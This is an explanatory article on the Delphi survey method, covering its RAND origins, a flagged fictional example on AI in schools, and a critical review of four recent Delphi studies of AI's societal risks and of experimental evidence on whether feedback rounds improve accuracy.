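# Delphi Studies of AI's Societal Impacts: How Anonymity and Feedback Rounds Change the Answers

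## What is a Delphi study, and how would one ask about AI's impacts?

A Delphi study is a survey in which a panel anonymously answers the same questions two or more times and sees a summary of the whole panel's answers before each new round. Members can then change their answers. The person or team running the study, called the facilitator, writes the questions, prepares the summaries and decides what the panel sees. Researchers use the method when they have too little data for a statistical forecast and must rely on the judgment of informed people. Military planners and technology forecasters were the first to use it, and health researchers now use it to write clinical guidelines.

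The effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society are an obvious subject for a Delphi study, because economists have no earlier AI transitions to extrapolate from and specialists disagree. A researcher could gather these specialists in a room, or send each of them one questionnaire and average the replies. A Delphi study is a middle option in which panellists learn what the others think without meeting. Researchers have argued since the late 1960s about whether this exchange makes the answers better or only more alike.

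### Four features and the faults of meetings

Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, define a Delphi study by anonymity, iteration (asking the same question again), controlled feedback of the panel's judgments, and statistical aggregation of the final answers. These features are meant to avoid the problems of face-to-face discussion, three of which Dalkey (1969) named in *The Delphi Method*. The person who talks most sways the group, although talkativeness has little to do with knowledge. Much of the conversation, which Dalkey called noise, serves the interests of individuals or the group and doesn't help solve the problem. Members also shift their judgments towards the majority's, as Solomon Asch's conformity experiments had shown.

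Anonymity keeps the most talkative person from dominating the group. Panellists fill in questionnaires alone and don't learn who gave which answer, though the facilitator usually knows. A famous professor's opinion therefore looks like anyone else's to the rest of the panel.

Delphi panelists answer anonymously over several rounds, so they can change their minds in private. Brown's *Delphi Process* (1968) lists reluctance to abandon a publicly stated opinion among the common problems of round-table discussion, and Rowe and Wright make the same point in terms of losing face.

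Controlled feedback reduces noise because the facilitator sends the panel only a short summary of the previous round. This also gives the facilitator a good deal of power, since the panel never sees what the summary omits.

Statistical aggregation reduces the pressure to conform. The facilitator takes the average of the last round's answers, usually the median, as the group's answer, so every member's answer counts and the panel doesn't need to agree. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, conceded that seeing the range of other people's opinions still exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure".

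The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force. Dalkey dates repeated questioning with controlled feedback to 1953, when he and the mathematician Olaf Helmer added it to earlier RAND work on combining experts' forecasts. Their first panel had seven members (four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer), according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. They estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. Brown reports that the largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest after five questionnaires. Dalkey and Helmer published the experiment openly a decade later in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963),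 where they gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Gordon and Helmer used the method for long-range forecasting in their 1964 study, which had 82 respondents across six panels, including one on automation. By 1969 Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies were complete, under way or in planning. RAND also published a sharp early critique, *Delphi Assessment*, in which Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

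### One AI question, round by round

Suppose a ministry of education wants to know how AI will affect secondary schools by 2032. It recruits eleven people, including teachers, exam-board officials, education researchers and software engineers. The people and numbers in this example are fictional, but the steps below follow the classical procedure as Rowe and Wright describe it.

In the first round, the facilitator asks the panellists which effects of AI on secondary schooling they expect, without giving them a list. This lets them name the issues themselves, since they may find a ready-made questionnaire unbalanced or incomplete. They send back 43 statements, many of which overlap. One teacher writes that the homework essay is finished, and an exam official writes that nobody can vouch for who wrote a piece of coursework. The facilitator merges these into a single item, "schools stop counting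 essays written at home towards final grades", and ends up with fifteen items in all.

Merging suggestions takes judgment and affects what the panel rates in later rounds. An education researcher's worry that pupils will forget how to write could be merged into the essay item or kept as a separate one, but if it is lost at this stage, the panel never rates it. Gordon and Helmer pared their science panel's suggestions down to 49 items in the same way. Many facilitators skip the open round and start from their own list, which Rowe and Wright attribute to convenience for both facilitators and panelists.

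In round two the panellists rate each item's importance from 1 to 9. For the essay item they also estimate the percentage of the country's secondary schools that will no longer count home-written essays in 2032. The table shows these estimates through the rest of the study.

| Round | The eleven answers, lowest to highest (%) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
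| Two | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 90 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Three | 10, 20, 20, 25, 25, 30, 35, 40, 40, 50, 90 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Four | 15, 20, 20, 25, 25, 30, 35, 40, 40, 45, 90 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

The median is the middle answer, with as many answers below it as above. In round two it is 30. The lower quartile is the middle of the five answers below the median, and the upper quartile is the middle of the five above it (conventions differ slightly for small panels). The interquartile range is the distance between the two quartiles, here 45 percentage points, and measures how widely the middle half of the panel disagrees. Facilitators prefer the median to the mean because extreme answers have little effect on it. The mean of the round-two answers is about 39. If the highest answer were 100 instead of 90, the mean would rise but the median would stay at 30.

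In round three, everyone receives the median and the two quartiles and answers again. Anyone whose new answer still lies outside the quartiles must say why. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes this as an invitation to defend the answer or re-evaluate it. Two people remain outside. An exam official who answered 10% writes that grading rules take years to change. A teacher who answered 90% writes that no software can reliably tell who wrote an essay, and that her school has already moved all graded writing into the classroom.

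In round four, the facilitator adds their reasons, without names, to the new median and quartiles. Two panellists change their estimates by five points each, and nobody else makes a change. The facilitator stops there and reports a median of 30%, with quartiles of 20% and 40%.

Delphi researchers often conflate convergence, stability and consensus. Convergence is a fall in the spread of answers, which happened here between rounds two and three, when the interquartile range dropped from 45 points to 20. Stability is a lack of change from one round to the next, whether or not people agree, and the panel reached it in round four. Consensus is agreement that meets a threshold the researchers choose. If the ministry had required 75% of the panel to be within ten points of the median, this panel would have fallen short, because only eight of the eleven (73%) gave answers from 20 to 40. The same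 answers would have met a 70% threshold.

A Delphi study classically stops when answers are stable from one round to the next. Rowe and Wright think three rounds after the open one are generally enough, partly because panellists drop out as the rounds go on. They also warn that panellists may have good reasons to settle on different answers, as the teacher at 90% does, and that adding rounds to force consensus would then be a mistake.

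The panel's answers in the table grew much more alike, but the median stayed at 30% because, as Dalkey pointed out, a median changes only when somebody crosses it. Convergence alone therefore doesn't make the group's answer more accurate, though it is the most dependable result of a Delphi study. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that the spread of answers falls round after round, mostly between the first and the second. In the 1964 study, the interquartile range for the typical repeated question ended about five-eighths as wide as it began.

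Two variants change the procedure to suit other purposes. A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out the range of positions and arguments, not to reach agreement. A real-time Delphi has no rounds. Participants see the current group answer online and can revise their own at any time.

### A real case from 1964

The automation panel in Gordon and Helmer's study took a real AI question through these stages, with messier results than in the invented example. The question was first worded as "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". Panellists estimated by when this had an even chance of happening, and at least a quarter answered "never".

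The facilitators then reworded it to ask when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, the facilitators added a note that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

The interquartile range shrank from 40 years to 16, but it is unclear how much of that came from feedback, because the question also became narrower and panel membership fluctuated between rounds. For a similar pair of items on their science panel, Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that sharper wording had narrowed the answers. Comparing early and late rounds of a modern AI study raises the same problem if the facilitator revised the items along the way.

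### Lists, ratings and forecasts

A facilitator can ask a panel to list impacts, to rate how important or severe each one is, or to forecast them with a date or a probability. Members of the 1964 automation panel listed ten measures against unemployment caused by automation, rated each for effectiveness and desirability, and forecast when the IQ-test machine would arrive.

Only the forecast can later turn out right or wrong. Three-quarters of the panel had given at least even odds that a machine of the kind described would exist by 2000, and none did. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a look back at the study for RAND, Bauman (2020) could score the population forecast just as plainly. The experts had predicted 8 billion people by 2100, and the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. Bauman also counted it as a success that robots had eliminated some jobs, but that prediction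 was so vague that it was almost certain to come true.

Many of AI's expected impacts are hard to date because they build up gradually. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had sometimes asked for the date of an event that was "inherently a matter of gradual development". A threshold helps by giving later researchers something to count. One of their items specified office automation "leading to displacement" of 25% of the current workforce, though a researcher checking it would still have to decide which job losses automation caused.

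Publishing a forecast can also affect whether it comes true. If a respected panel announces that AI will wipe out a profession, students may avoid it and employers may stop hiring. One of Gordon and Helmer's panellists objected that such forecasts might fulfil or defeat themselves, which would make an honest answer logically impossible. Gordon and Helmer replied with a mathematical argument. Let *f(x)* be the probability of the event once the public has heard the panel put it at *x*. If *f(x)* has no jumps as *x* runs from 0 to 1, then *f(x) = x* for at least one value of *x*. At that value the announced probability is also the true one, so a consistent forecast exists. This answers the logical objection, but a panellist could still shade an answer to influence events, a danger that Gordon and Helmer accepted as real.

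A list of impacts can't be tested this way. Later events can show that it left something out, but a listed impact that hasn't happened counts against the list only if someone said when to expect it.

Ratings are even harder to check. The automation panel rated new types of employment as highly desirable and moderately to highly effective. It gave laws to protect household and service jobs from automation a negative rating for desirability and a near-zero one for effectiveness. Across the ten measures, the ratings for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood of adoption rose and fell together. The best measures may have been the most likely to be adopted, or people may rate whatever they favour as effective and likely. A researcher could check the likelihood ratings if the panel had named a country and a year, but could not check the desirability ratings against any event.

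Dalkey saw this difficulty in 1969. Organisations were already using Delphi studies to weigh their objectives, but every experiment behind the method had dealt with facts. His own questions came from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, because he needed answers he could verify. For value judgments he proposed three indirect tests: the answers should cluster rather than scatter evenly or split into two camps, they should converge after feedback, and two similar panels should arrive at similar ratings. He had not yet run these tests, and he noted some evidence that people who simply report how they feel about a question hardly converge. A panel would also pass the convergence test easily if its members merely disliked standing apart from the group.

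## What have Delphi panels on AI's impacts asked, and what did they find?

Panels on AI still list, rate and forecast impacts, much as Gordon and Helmer's did in 1964, but the people who run them have followed the Delphi procedure loosely. Between 2019 and 2025, four teams ran what they called Delphi studies on AI's wider effects. Only one team asked its panel the same questions more than once, and it has not published whether or how the answers changed between rounds.

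Many other panels have dealt with AI in a single field. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, cite panels on pathology laboratories, car manufacturing and academic integrity in universities. They note that very few panels, if any, had asked how governments should handle AI.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the four studies and the closest to the classical Delphi method. A team from MIT's FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts in 37 countries to assess how much harm AI could do by 2030, who would suffer it and who ought to prevent it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design.

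The team skipped the open first round and took its 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Some of the 24 are familiar harms such as fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy. Others are broader, such as "competitive dynamics", a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

Panellists said which risks they knew about and rated only those, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they estimated the severity of the harm. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industry sectors were, and how much responsibility each kind of actor bore. A separate question let every panellist pick up to three top concerns from the whole list.

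The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) finished all three. Before the second and third rounds, the team sent out histograms of the numerical answers, the panellists' written reasons without names, and summaries that a language model had drafted from those reasons. Panellists could then revise their answers.

The survey software pre-filled each panellist's earlier answers. This saved a good deal of time, but it makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret. The panellist may have read the other side's reasons and kept their view, or may have clicked through to the next page without reconsidering.

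Panellists may also have received less feedback on their severity estimates than on their other ratings. Saeri and colleagues publish examples of feedback from rounds two and three for vulnerability but only from round three for severity, which suggests that panellists could revise their severity estimates once rather than twice.

### The 100-point question

For each risk, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. The table shows how the team defined the levels for deaths and financial losses, and gives example answers from two invented panellists.

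| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None | None | 1–99 | Up to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Financial loss | Under $10,000 | $10,000–$1 million | $1 million–$100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Invented panellist A | 5 | 10 | 35 | 30 | 20 |
| Invented panellist B | 0 | 5 | 50 | 35 | 10 |

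The mean severity is the average of the levels, numbered 1 to 5, weighted by the points on each. For panellist A this is (5×1 + 10×2 + 35×3 + 30×4 + 20×5) / 100 = 3.5. Panellist B's mean is also 3.5, but A thinks a catastrophe is twice as likely as B does. If both had given only a rating of 3.5 out of 5, their answers would have hidden this disagreement.

The mean also has a weakness, because it treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor. The first step means passing a million deaths, while the second means going from light injuries to serious ones. The chance of catastrophe is therefore more informative, and it is the figure that made the study's headlines.

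The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team originally set the floor for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after six pilot testers found it too low, since estimates of current damage from cybercrime already exceed $10 billion. The scale covers ten areas of harm and defines several of them in words, so "global democratic collapse" also counts as catastrophic. The team accepts that two panellists who both answer 20% may have quite different disasters in mind.

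### What the panel expected by 2030

Everyone answered the severity question for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
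|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Three of them are in the table (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation), and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5% in either scenario.

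The order of the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The catastrophe figures also have wide margins of error, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. The mitigation results are hard to interpret too. The team described the scenario in a single sentence, fearing that more detail would anchor people on numbers they couldn't picture, and it accepts that panellists probably imagined different policies. Risks that started high also had more room to fall.

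Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line a reference level for comparing risks and say that the averages summarise expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. MIT's web page *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* omits these caveats and states in a heading that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" a probability of at least 10%. A reader who sees only the web page could easily mistake the panel's average opinion for a measurement.

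These forecasts end in September 2030, so later events can count for or against them. The total of the probabilities is the number of risks the panel should expect to become catastrophic, even if the risks are correlated. With the table's figures and 10% for each of the other 13 risks above the line, that total is already more than two of the 24. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. It need not be close to 100%, because they expect the risks to be correlated, so a few very bad futures might account for most of the total. One event could also count under several headings, as an AI-designed bioweapon would under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Still, if five years of business as usual pass and none of the 24 risks has come near the catastrophic level by 2030, the panel's figures will look too high.

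### Comparison with forecasters

The panel's figures can be partly checked against other forecasts of AI disasters. Saeri and colleagues write that their averages agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, because an estimate of 10% is within an order of magnitude of anything from 1% to 100%. The question they cite from Metaculus, a forecasting site, also uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which differs from the panel's.

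The gap is much bigger with forecasting tournaments, in which people make and defend probability estimates over several months. According to a footnote in the paper, tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Even the top of that range is nearly 30 times smaller than 10%, and about 60 times smaller than the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities.

The team attributes the gap to different definitions. One tournament required 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required only 1 million and also accepted financial and political catastrophes. That must explain part of the gap, since a disaster that kills 800 million people is much less likely than one that costs $100 billion.

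The other possible explanation is that the panel was too worried. The team concedes that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and that those who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more concerned than their colleagues. These data can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. To find out, a researcher would need to ask both groups the same question, with the same definition of catastrophe.

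### Vulnerability, responsibility and two rules for consensus

The groups the panel considered most vulnerable to AI's risks were mostly not the ones it considered most responsible for preventing them. On a five-point scale, AI users and members of the public affected by AI got median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the public's median responsibility rating was only 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) got 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks. The panel rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Among industries, it considered information, finance and national security most at risk.

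When all the panellists could choose their top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% chose the second, power centralisation. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth by severity. Everyone voted on concerns, but only panellists who claimed to know a risk rated its severity, so this difference could come from who answered, from the question, or from both.

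Saeri and colleagues report that agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the actor-and-risk pairs with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". How much this shows depends on the rule for consensus, which the team states in two ways. In the methods section, at least 90% of the answers must lie within one point of the median and more than 60% must be on the median. A supplementary file gives the second threshold as more than 50%.

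The version also affects the pattern. A median of 5, the top of the scale, means that more than half the panel answered 5, so the 50% condition is always met at the ends of the scale. An item with a median of 3 can easily miss it. The 90% condition is stricter at the ends, since it accepts only answers of 4 and 5 when the median is 5, but accepts 2, 3 and 4 when the median is 3. The panel probably did agree more at the extremes, but part of the contrast between 81% and 14% may come from the 50% condition itself.

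### No comparison between rounds

The paper reports one set of results without comparing rounds, so readers can't tell whether the answers converged, whether the estimated chance of catastrophe rose or fell after panellists saw the histograms, or how many panellists changed their answers. The team has posted its data publicly, so anyone could work this out if the files separate the rounds.

The paper includes a selection of written comments, which show that the feedback changed some panellists' minds. One raised their scores for competitive dynamics "after reviewing expert comments" because they had decided that many severe scenarios start with corner-cutting in a race. Another agreed with the others' comments and changed education's rating from minimally to highly vulnerable to the risks of many AI systems interacting.

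Other panellists read the feedback and kept their answers. One who thought regulators were minimally responsible for AI-enabled fraud argued that blaming them would be like holding judges responsible for crimes. Another insisted that estate agents and landlords were far more exposed to false information than the rest of the panel believed, because rental and sales scams were already common.

The team chose three to five excerpts for each risk, looking for comments that were representative, distinct, concrete and clear. The excerpts are good evidence that panellists engaged with one another's reasons, but they can't show how often panellists changed their minds or which way the averages moved.

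### Panels that got new questions each round

The other three teams asked something different each time, so even their complete data could not show answers converging.

The earliest of these studies, *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), surveyed experts on AI ethics between October 2019 and October 2020, before the release of ChatGPT. It invited 231 people and received 41 usable answers in the first round, 26 in the second and 43 in the third. At least 17 third-round respondents had therefore not taken part in the second round.

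In round one, panellists answered open questions about which ethical and human rights issues were most important and how to deal with them. Lack of transparency came up 19 times, and privacy and bias 17 times each. The team sent a link to a 14-page summary of the replies with the next invitation. In round two, the panel rated the issues and 52 countermeasures from 1 to 5. Misuse of data scored highest for the number of people it would affect, bias for its importance to society, and the disappearance of jobs for the attention it would attract. In round three, panellists picked the three most urgent of the 15 highest-scoring countermeasures.

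Stahl and colleagues had hoped for agreement and reported with some surprise that none emerged. Education, investigative journalism and the exchange of good practice were among the best-rated measures, while legislation was not in the top group. The team acknowledges that the ratings were too close together to support an exact ranking. The lack of consensus is weak evidence about whether AI experts can converge, because no panelist rated a measure again after seeing the group's ratings for it.

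Ojanen and colleagues, from the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki and the University of Turku, ran a two-round Policy Delphi on European AI governance between April and June 2024. They did not aim for consensus. Of the 203 people they invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. In total, 29 experts from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry took part, but only 12 answered both rounds.

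In the first round, panellists rated eight statements about the future from 1 to 5 for both probability and desirability. The most desirable was that robust global institutions for AI governance would exist by 2030, with a mean of 4.38, followed by new ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions, such as citizen panels, at 4.14. These two ranked only fifth and sixth for probability, at 2.91 and 2.82. The most probable statement, at 4.18, was that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, and the panel rated it the least desirable. Ojanen and colleagues call this the desirability–probability gap. Stahl and colleagues had found a similar gap across 52 measures, which averaged 3.99 for desirability and 3.21 for probability.

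A 4 for "desirable" and a 4 for "likely" measure different things, so the size of the gap between the two ratings has no clear meaning. The ranking is more informative. In the 1964 automation panel, ratings of desirability and likelihood rose and fell together, whereas the European panel could strongly want a policy without expecting it. But the gap comes from a single first-round survey with 22 respondents. The panel never rated these statements again, so feedback played no part in the result.

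In the second round, panellists rated concrete policies for keeping the EU's AI Act, its 2024 law on AI, useful as the technology changes. Giving the authorities that enforce it enough money and staff rated highest, with a mean of 4.44 out of 5. Two measures the EU itself favours scored lower, with 3.61 for a technology-neutral definition of AI and 3.39 for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. Four-fifths of the panel disagreed with continued reliance on self-regulation by industry, though only one of the 19 respondents came from industry.

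The team included some general findings from round one in the second questionnaire but did not send the detailed results. They explained that there was too much material and that new participants had no earlier answers to refine. They also saw no need to push a Policy Delphi towards consensus.

They nevertheless reported levels of consensus, using a much looser rule than the MIT team's. They called consensus "high" if at least 80% of the answers fell on two neighbouring points of the scale. When asked whether governments would severely restrict large AI models for safety reasons in the next few years, 41% of the panel answered "unlikely" and 41% "neutral", which counted as high consensus. This result would have failed either version of the MIT rule, because only 41% of the panel chose the median answer.

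The British study appears not to have used feedback. For the UK government, the research company Ipsos interviewed 22 AI specialists for an hour each, starting in February 2024, and drew up a list of issues from what they said. In April and May, 18 experts filled in a survey on how urgently each issue needed a policy response and how likely various developments were over ten years. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth, 2026) calls this a Delphi study but mentions no feedback or second rating. By the usual definition, it is an open first round followed by an ordinary survey.

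The experts agreed that the British public understood little about AI and that schools should teach the basics. They expected the skills that AI professionals need to change greatly within ten years. For everyone else, they expected AI to take over particular tasks more than whole jobs, at least in the near future. They were split on whether technical skills would lose value as AI tools became easier to use. They also disagreed on whether people should learn to recognise AI-generated content. Some thought this was critical, while others thought it was hopeless and wanted a legal duty to disclose the use of AI.

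The experts hadn't seen one another's answers, so group pressure can't explain this agreement. In that respect, it is cleaner evidence of a shared view than agreement reached after two rounds of seeing histograms of the group's answers would be. But the experts also had no chance to learn from one another.

The table sets the four designs side by side.

| Study | Who answered | Rounds | What the panel saw between rounds | What changed between rounds |
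|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and colleagues | Experts on AI ethics and human rights: 41, then 26, then 43 | Three, 2019–2020 | Written summaries of the previous round | Unknown, because each round asked different questions |
| Clemence and colleagues | AI specialists: 22 in interviews, 18 in the survey | Interviews and one survey, 2024 | No feedback described | Nothing to compare, because panellists rated the issues once |
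| Ojanen and colleagues | 29 European experts on AI policy, 12 of them in both rounds | Two, 2024 | General findings, without detailed results | Unknown, because each round asked different questions |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts on AI risk, 214 of them in all three rounds | Three, 2025 | Histograms, written reasons and summaries of the reasons | Not published, though some panellists describe changing their ratings |

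## Do more rounds make the answers more accurate?

The AI panels can't yet show whether extra rounds improve accuracy, because three of the four never repeated a question and the MIT team's forecasts run to 2030. Researchers have instead tested this with questions whose answers they could look up, either at once or a few months later. On such questions, a panel's median usually becomes slightly more accurate between the first round and the second. Agreement increases much more than accuracy, and whether accuracy improves at all depends on which panellists change their minds.

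### Dalkey's students

In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey and five colleagues at RAND paid students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer about 350 almanac questions in groups of 11 to 30. The questions included how many suicides the United States recorded in 1967 and how many women were marines at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. Usually they answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and quartiles for each, and answered again.

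First-round answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After feedback they were much closer together, but the median improved far less. Across 220 questions, the median moved closer to the truth on 89, moved further away on 51 and did not change on 80, so it improved about 64% of the time when it changed. None of the eleven groups had more medians that worsened than medians that improved.

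Dalkey measured a group's error as |ln(median ÷ true answer)|, which treats an answer double the right size and one half the right size as equally wrong. A perfect answer scores 0. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, list three series of almanac experiments in which groups with ordinary feedback cut their average error by only 4% to 5%. In the 1968 series, the average error fell from 1.04 to 1.00, so a typical median was wrong by a factor of 2.8 before feedback and 2.7 after it.

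To test forecasts rather than almanac questions, whose answers are already known, Dalkey and Brown asked 151 students in May 1969 to forecast 40 demographic, economic and political figures, none more than about six months ahead. They later found usable answers for 32. Between rounds, the medians improved in 35% of cases, worsened in 11% and stayed the same in 54%. For groups that gave a single number, the average error fell from 1.00 to 0.96. Other groups gave low, middle and high estimates, because earlier sessions had suggested this would help, but it made no significant difference.

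Agreement grew much faster than accuracy. For each forecast, Dalkey and Brown divided the group's error by the spread of its answers. This ratio rose after feedback on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. Before feedback, the spread was a fairly good guide to a group's accuracy (the correlation between spread and error on the forecasts was 0.63). After feedback, an equally narrow spread went with a larger error. Anyone who reads only the final quartiles of a Delphi study will therefore tend to overestimate the panel's accuracy.

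### Twelve studies to two

Rowe and Wright have twice counted the results of studies other than Dalkey's, in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) and in their 2001 chapter. Both times they found that in 12 studies Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of people who never interacted, in two they were less accurate, and in two they tied. Most of these studies made the comparison using the panel's own first and last rounds.

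In five of the 12 wins, accuracy rose significantly over the rounds, though two of those five may be separate analyses of the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been due to chance. The remaining two found an advantage only under certain conditions. Some other studies could not be counted because they did not report how answers differed between rounds.

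Even with 12 clear wins, we would know little about the size of the advantage, because a 1% improvement counts the same as a 50% improvement. In Dalkey and Brown's forecasts, the median improved 45 times and worsened 14 times, but the average error fell by only about 4%. Rowe and Wright themselves warn that the gain may not justify the time and money a Delphi study takes.

Rowe and Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. Their 1999 review also lists two ties, but the summary of their 2001 chapter lists only one. This is probably a slip and doesn't affect the conclusion. The body of the chapter names two tied studies and another in which each method did better on a different type of question.

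### Second thoughts without feedback

Panellists who answer again have had time to think as well as feedback to read, and either might explain the gain. Dalkey tried to separate the two. One group answered again after 24 hours without feedback, and its median improved on nine questions and worsened on nine. A parallel group that saw the median and quartiles improved on eight and worsened on five. A third group, which answered again after half an hour without feedback, improved on four and worsened on seven.

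Dalkey concluded that people improve only with feedback. Each group answered just 20 questions, which is too few to support this firmly, and a result of eight to five could easily be luck. In a third round, he gave the usual summary to both groups that had gone without feedback. One then improved on nine medians and worsened on five, but the other improved on six and worsened on six.

Later experiments suggested otherwise. Rowe and Wright cite two, by Boje and Murnighan (1982) and by Parenté and colleagues (1984), as evidence that feedback is superfluous or even harmful. *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques in Groups* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978), an early version of the first, reports the results for 324 undergraduates who answered four questions three times. Some worked in Delphi panels and, between rounds, read one another's estimates with a reason for each. Others worked alone and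 could revise their answers. A third group met face to face and did worse than both. The table compares the average answers of the Delphi panels and the people who worked alone.

| Question | Correct answer | Delphi panels, first → third trial | Working alone, first → third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men among 100 people who weigh 150 pounds | 81 | 74 → 79 | 73 → 73 |
| Men among 100 people who are 68 inches tall | 64 | 65 → 72 | 68 → 71 |
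| Diameter of Jupiter, in miles | 86,800 | 95,990 → 173,100 | 119,600 → 136,600 |
| Dollar bills in a pound | 490 | 653 → 816 | 942 → 1,018 |

The Delphi panels moved away from the truth on three of the four questions, which is why Rowe and Wright count this study as evidence against Delphi. The students who worked alone also moved away on three, and hardly moved on the fourth. By the last trial, the Delphi panels were closer on two questions and the students who worked alone were closer on the other two. When Boje and Murnighan pooled the results, the students who worked alone were slightly more accurate, but not significantly so. In the version they published in 1982, *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*, they call the individual estimates "somewhat more accurate". The experiment is better evidence that feedback didn't help than that it did harm. It is also a weak test, because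 it had only four questions and the group answers were means, which one wild guess about Jupiter could change a lot.

Confidence rose over the three trials both among Delphi panellists, from 3.52 to 4.21 on a seven-point scale, and among students who worked alone, from 3.05 to 3.46. A panel that reports greater confidence after several rounds may simply have got used to the questions.

Some of the benefit of a Delphi study may come before the first feedback. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, Sniezek (1989) asked established work groups to make real sales forecasts using four methods. The first Delphi round, when nobody had yet seen anyone else's answer, produced one of the largest improvements over the members' earlier individual forecasts. Rowe and Wright suggest that people think harder when they know others will see their estimates.

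### Averages, reasons and facts

Most of these experiments gave panellists only a median or a mean, so they could see that others disagreed but not why. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Rowe and Wright had the same people forecast economic and political events under three versions of the later rounds. In one, they answered again without feedback. In another, they saw the group's mean and median, and in the third, they saw other people's reasons without any averages.

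People changed their forecasts less when they saw reasons than when they saw averages or no feedback, but only the changes made after seeing reasons tended to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright infer that people yield more readily to group pressure (normative influence) than to new information (informational influence), although information improves their accuracy more.

Accuracy rose in all three conditions of the experiment, including the one without feedback, and rose most in the one with reasons. This is hard to reconcile with Rowe and Wright's later remark that changes in the other two conditions did not tend towards accuracy. Both can be true if a few large corrections outweighed many small errors, but the experiment does not establish that averages are useless and reasons essential.

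Dalkey had also found no benefit from sharing reasons. He asked students whose second answers lay outside the quartiles to explain them, then passed the explanations on to their group. That group's accuracy improved no more than that of a group that saw no reasons. The most likely explanation is that a student guessing the number of women marines has no reason that another student could learn from. Dalkey thought that "piling opinion on opinion" would soon stop helping, but that hard information might be different.

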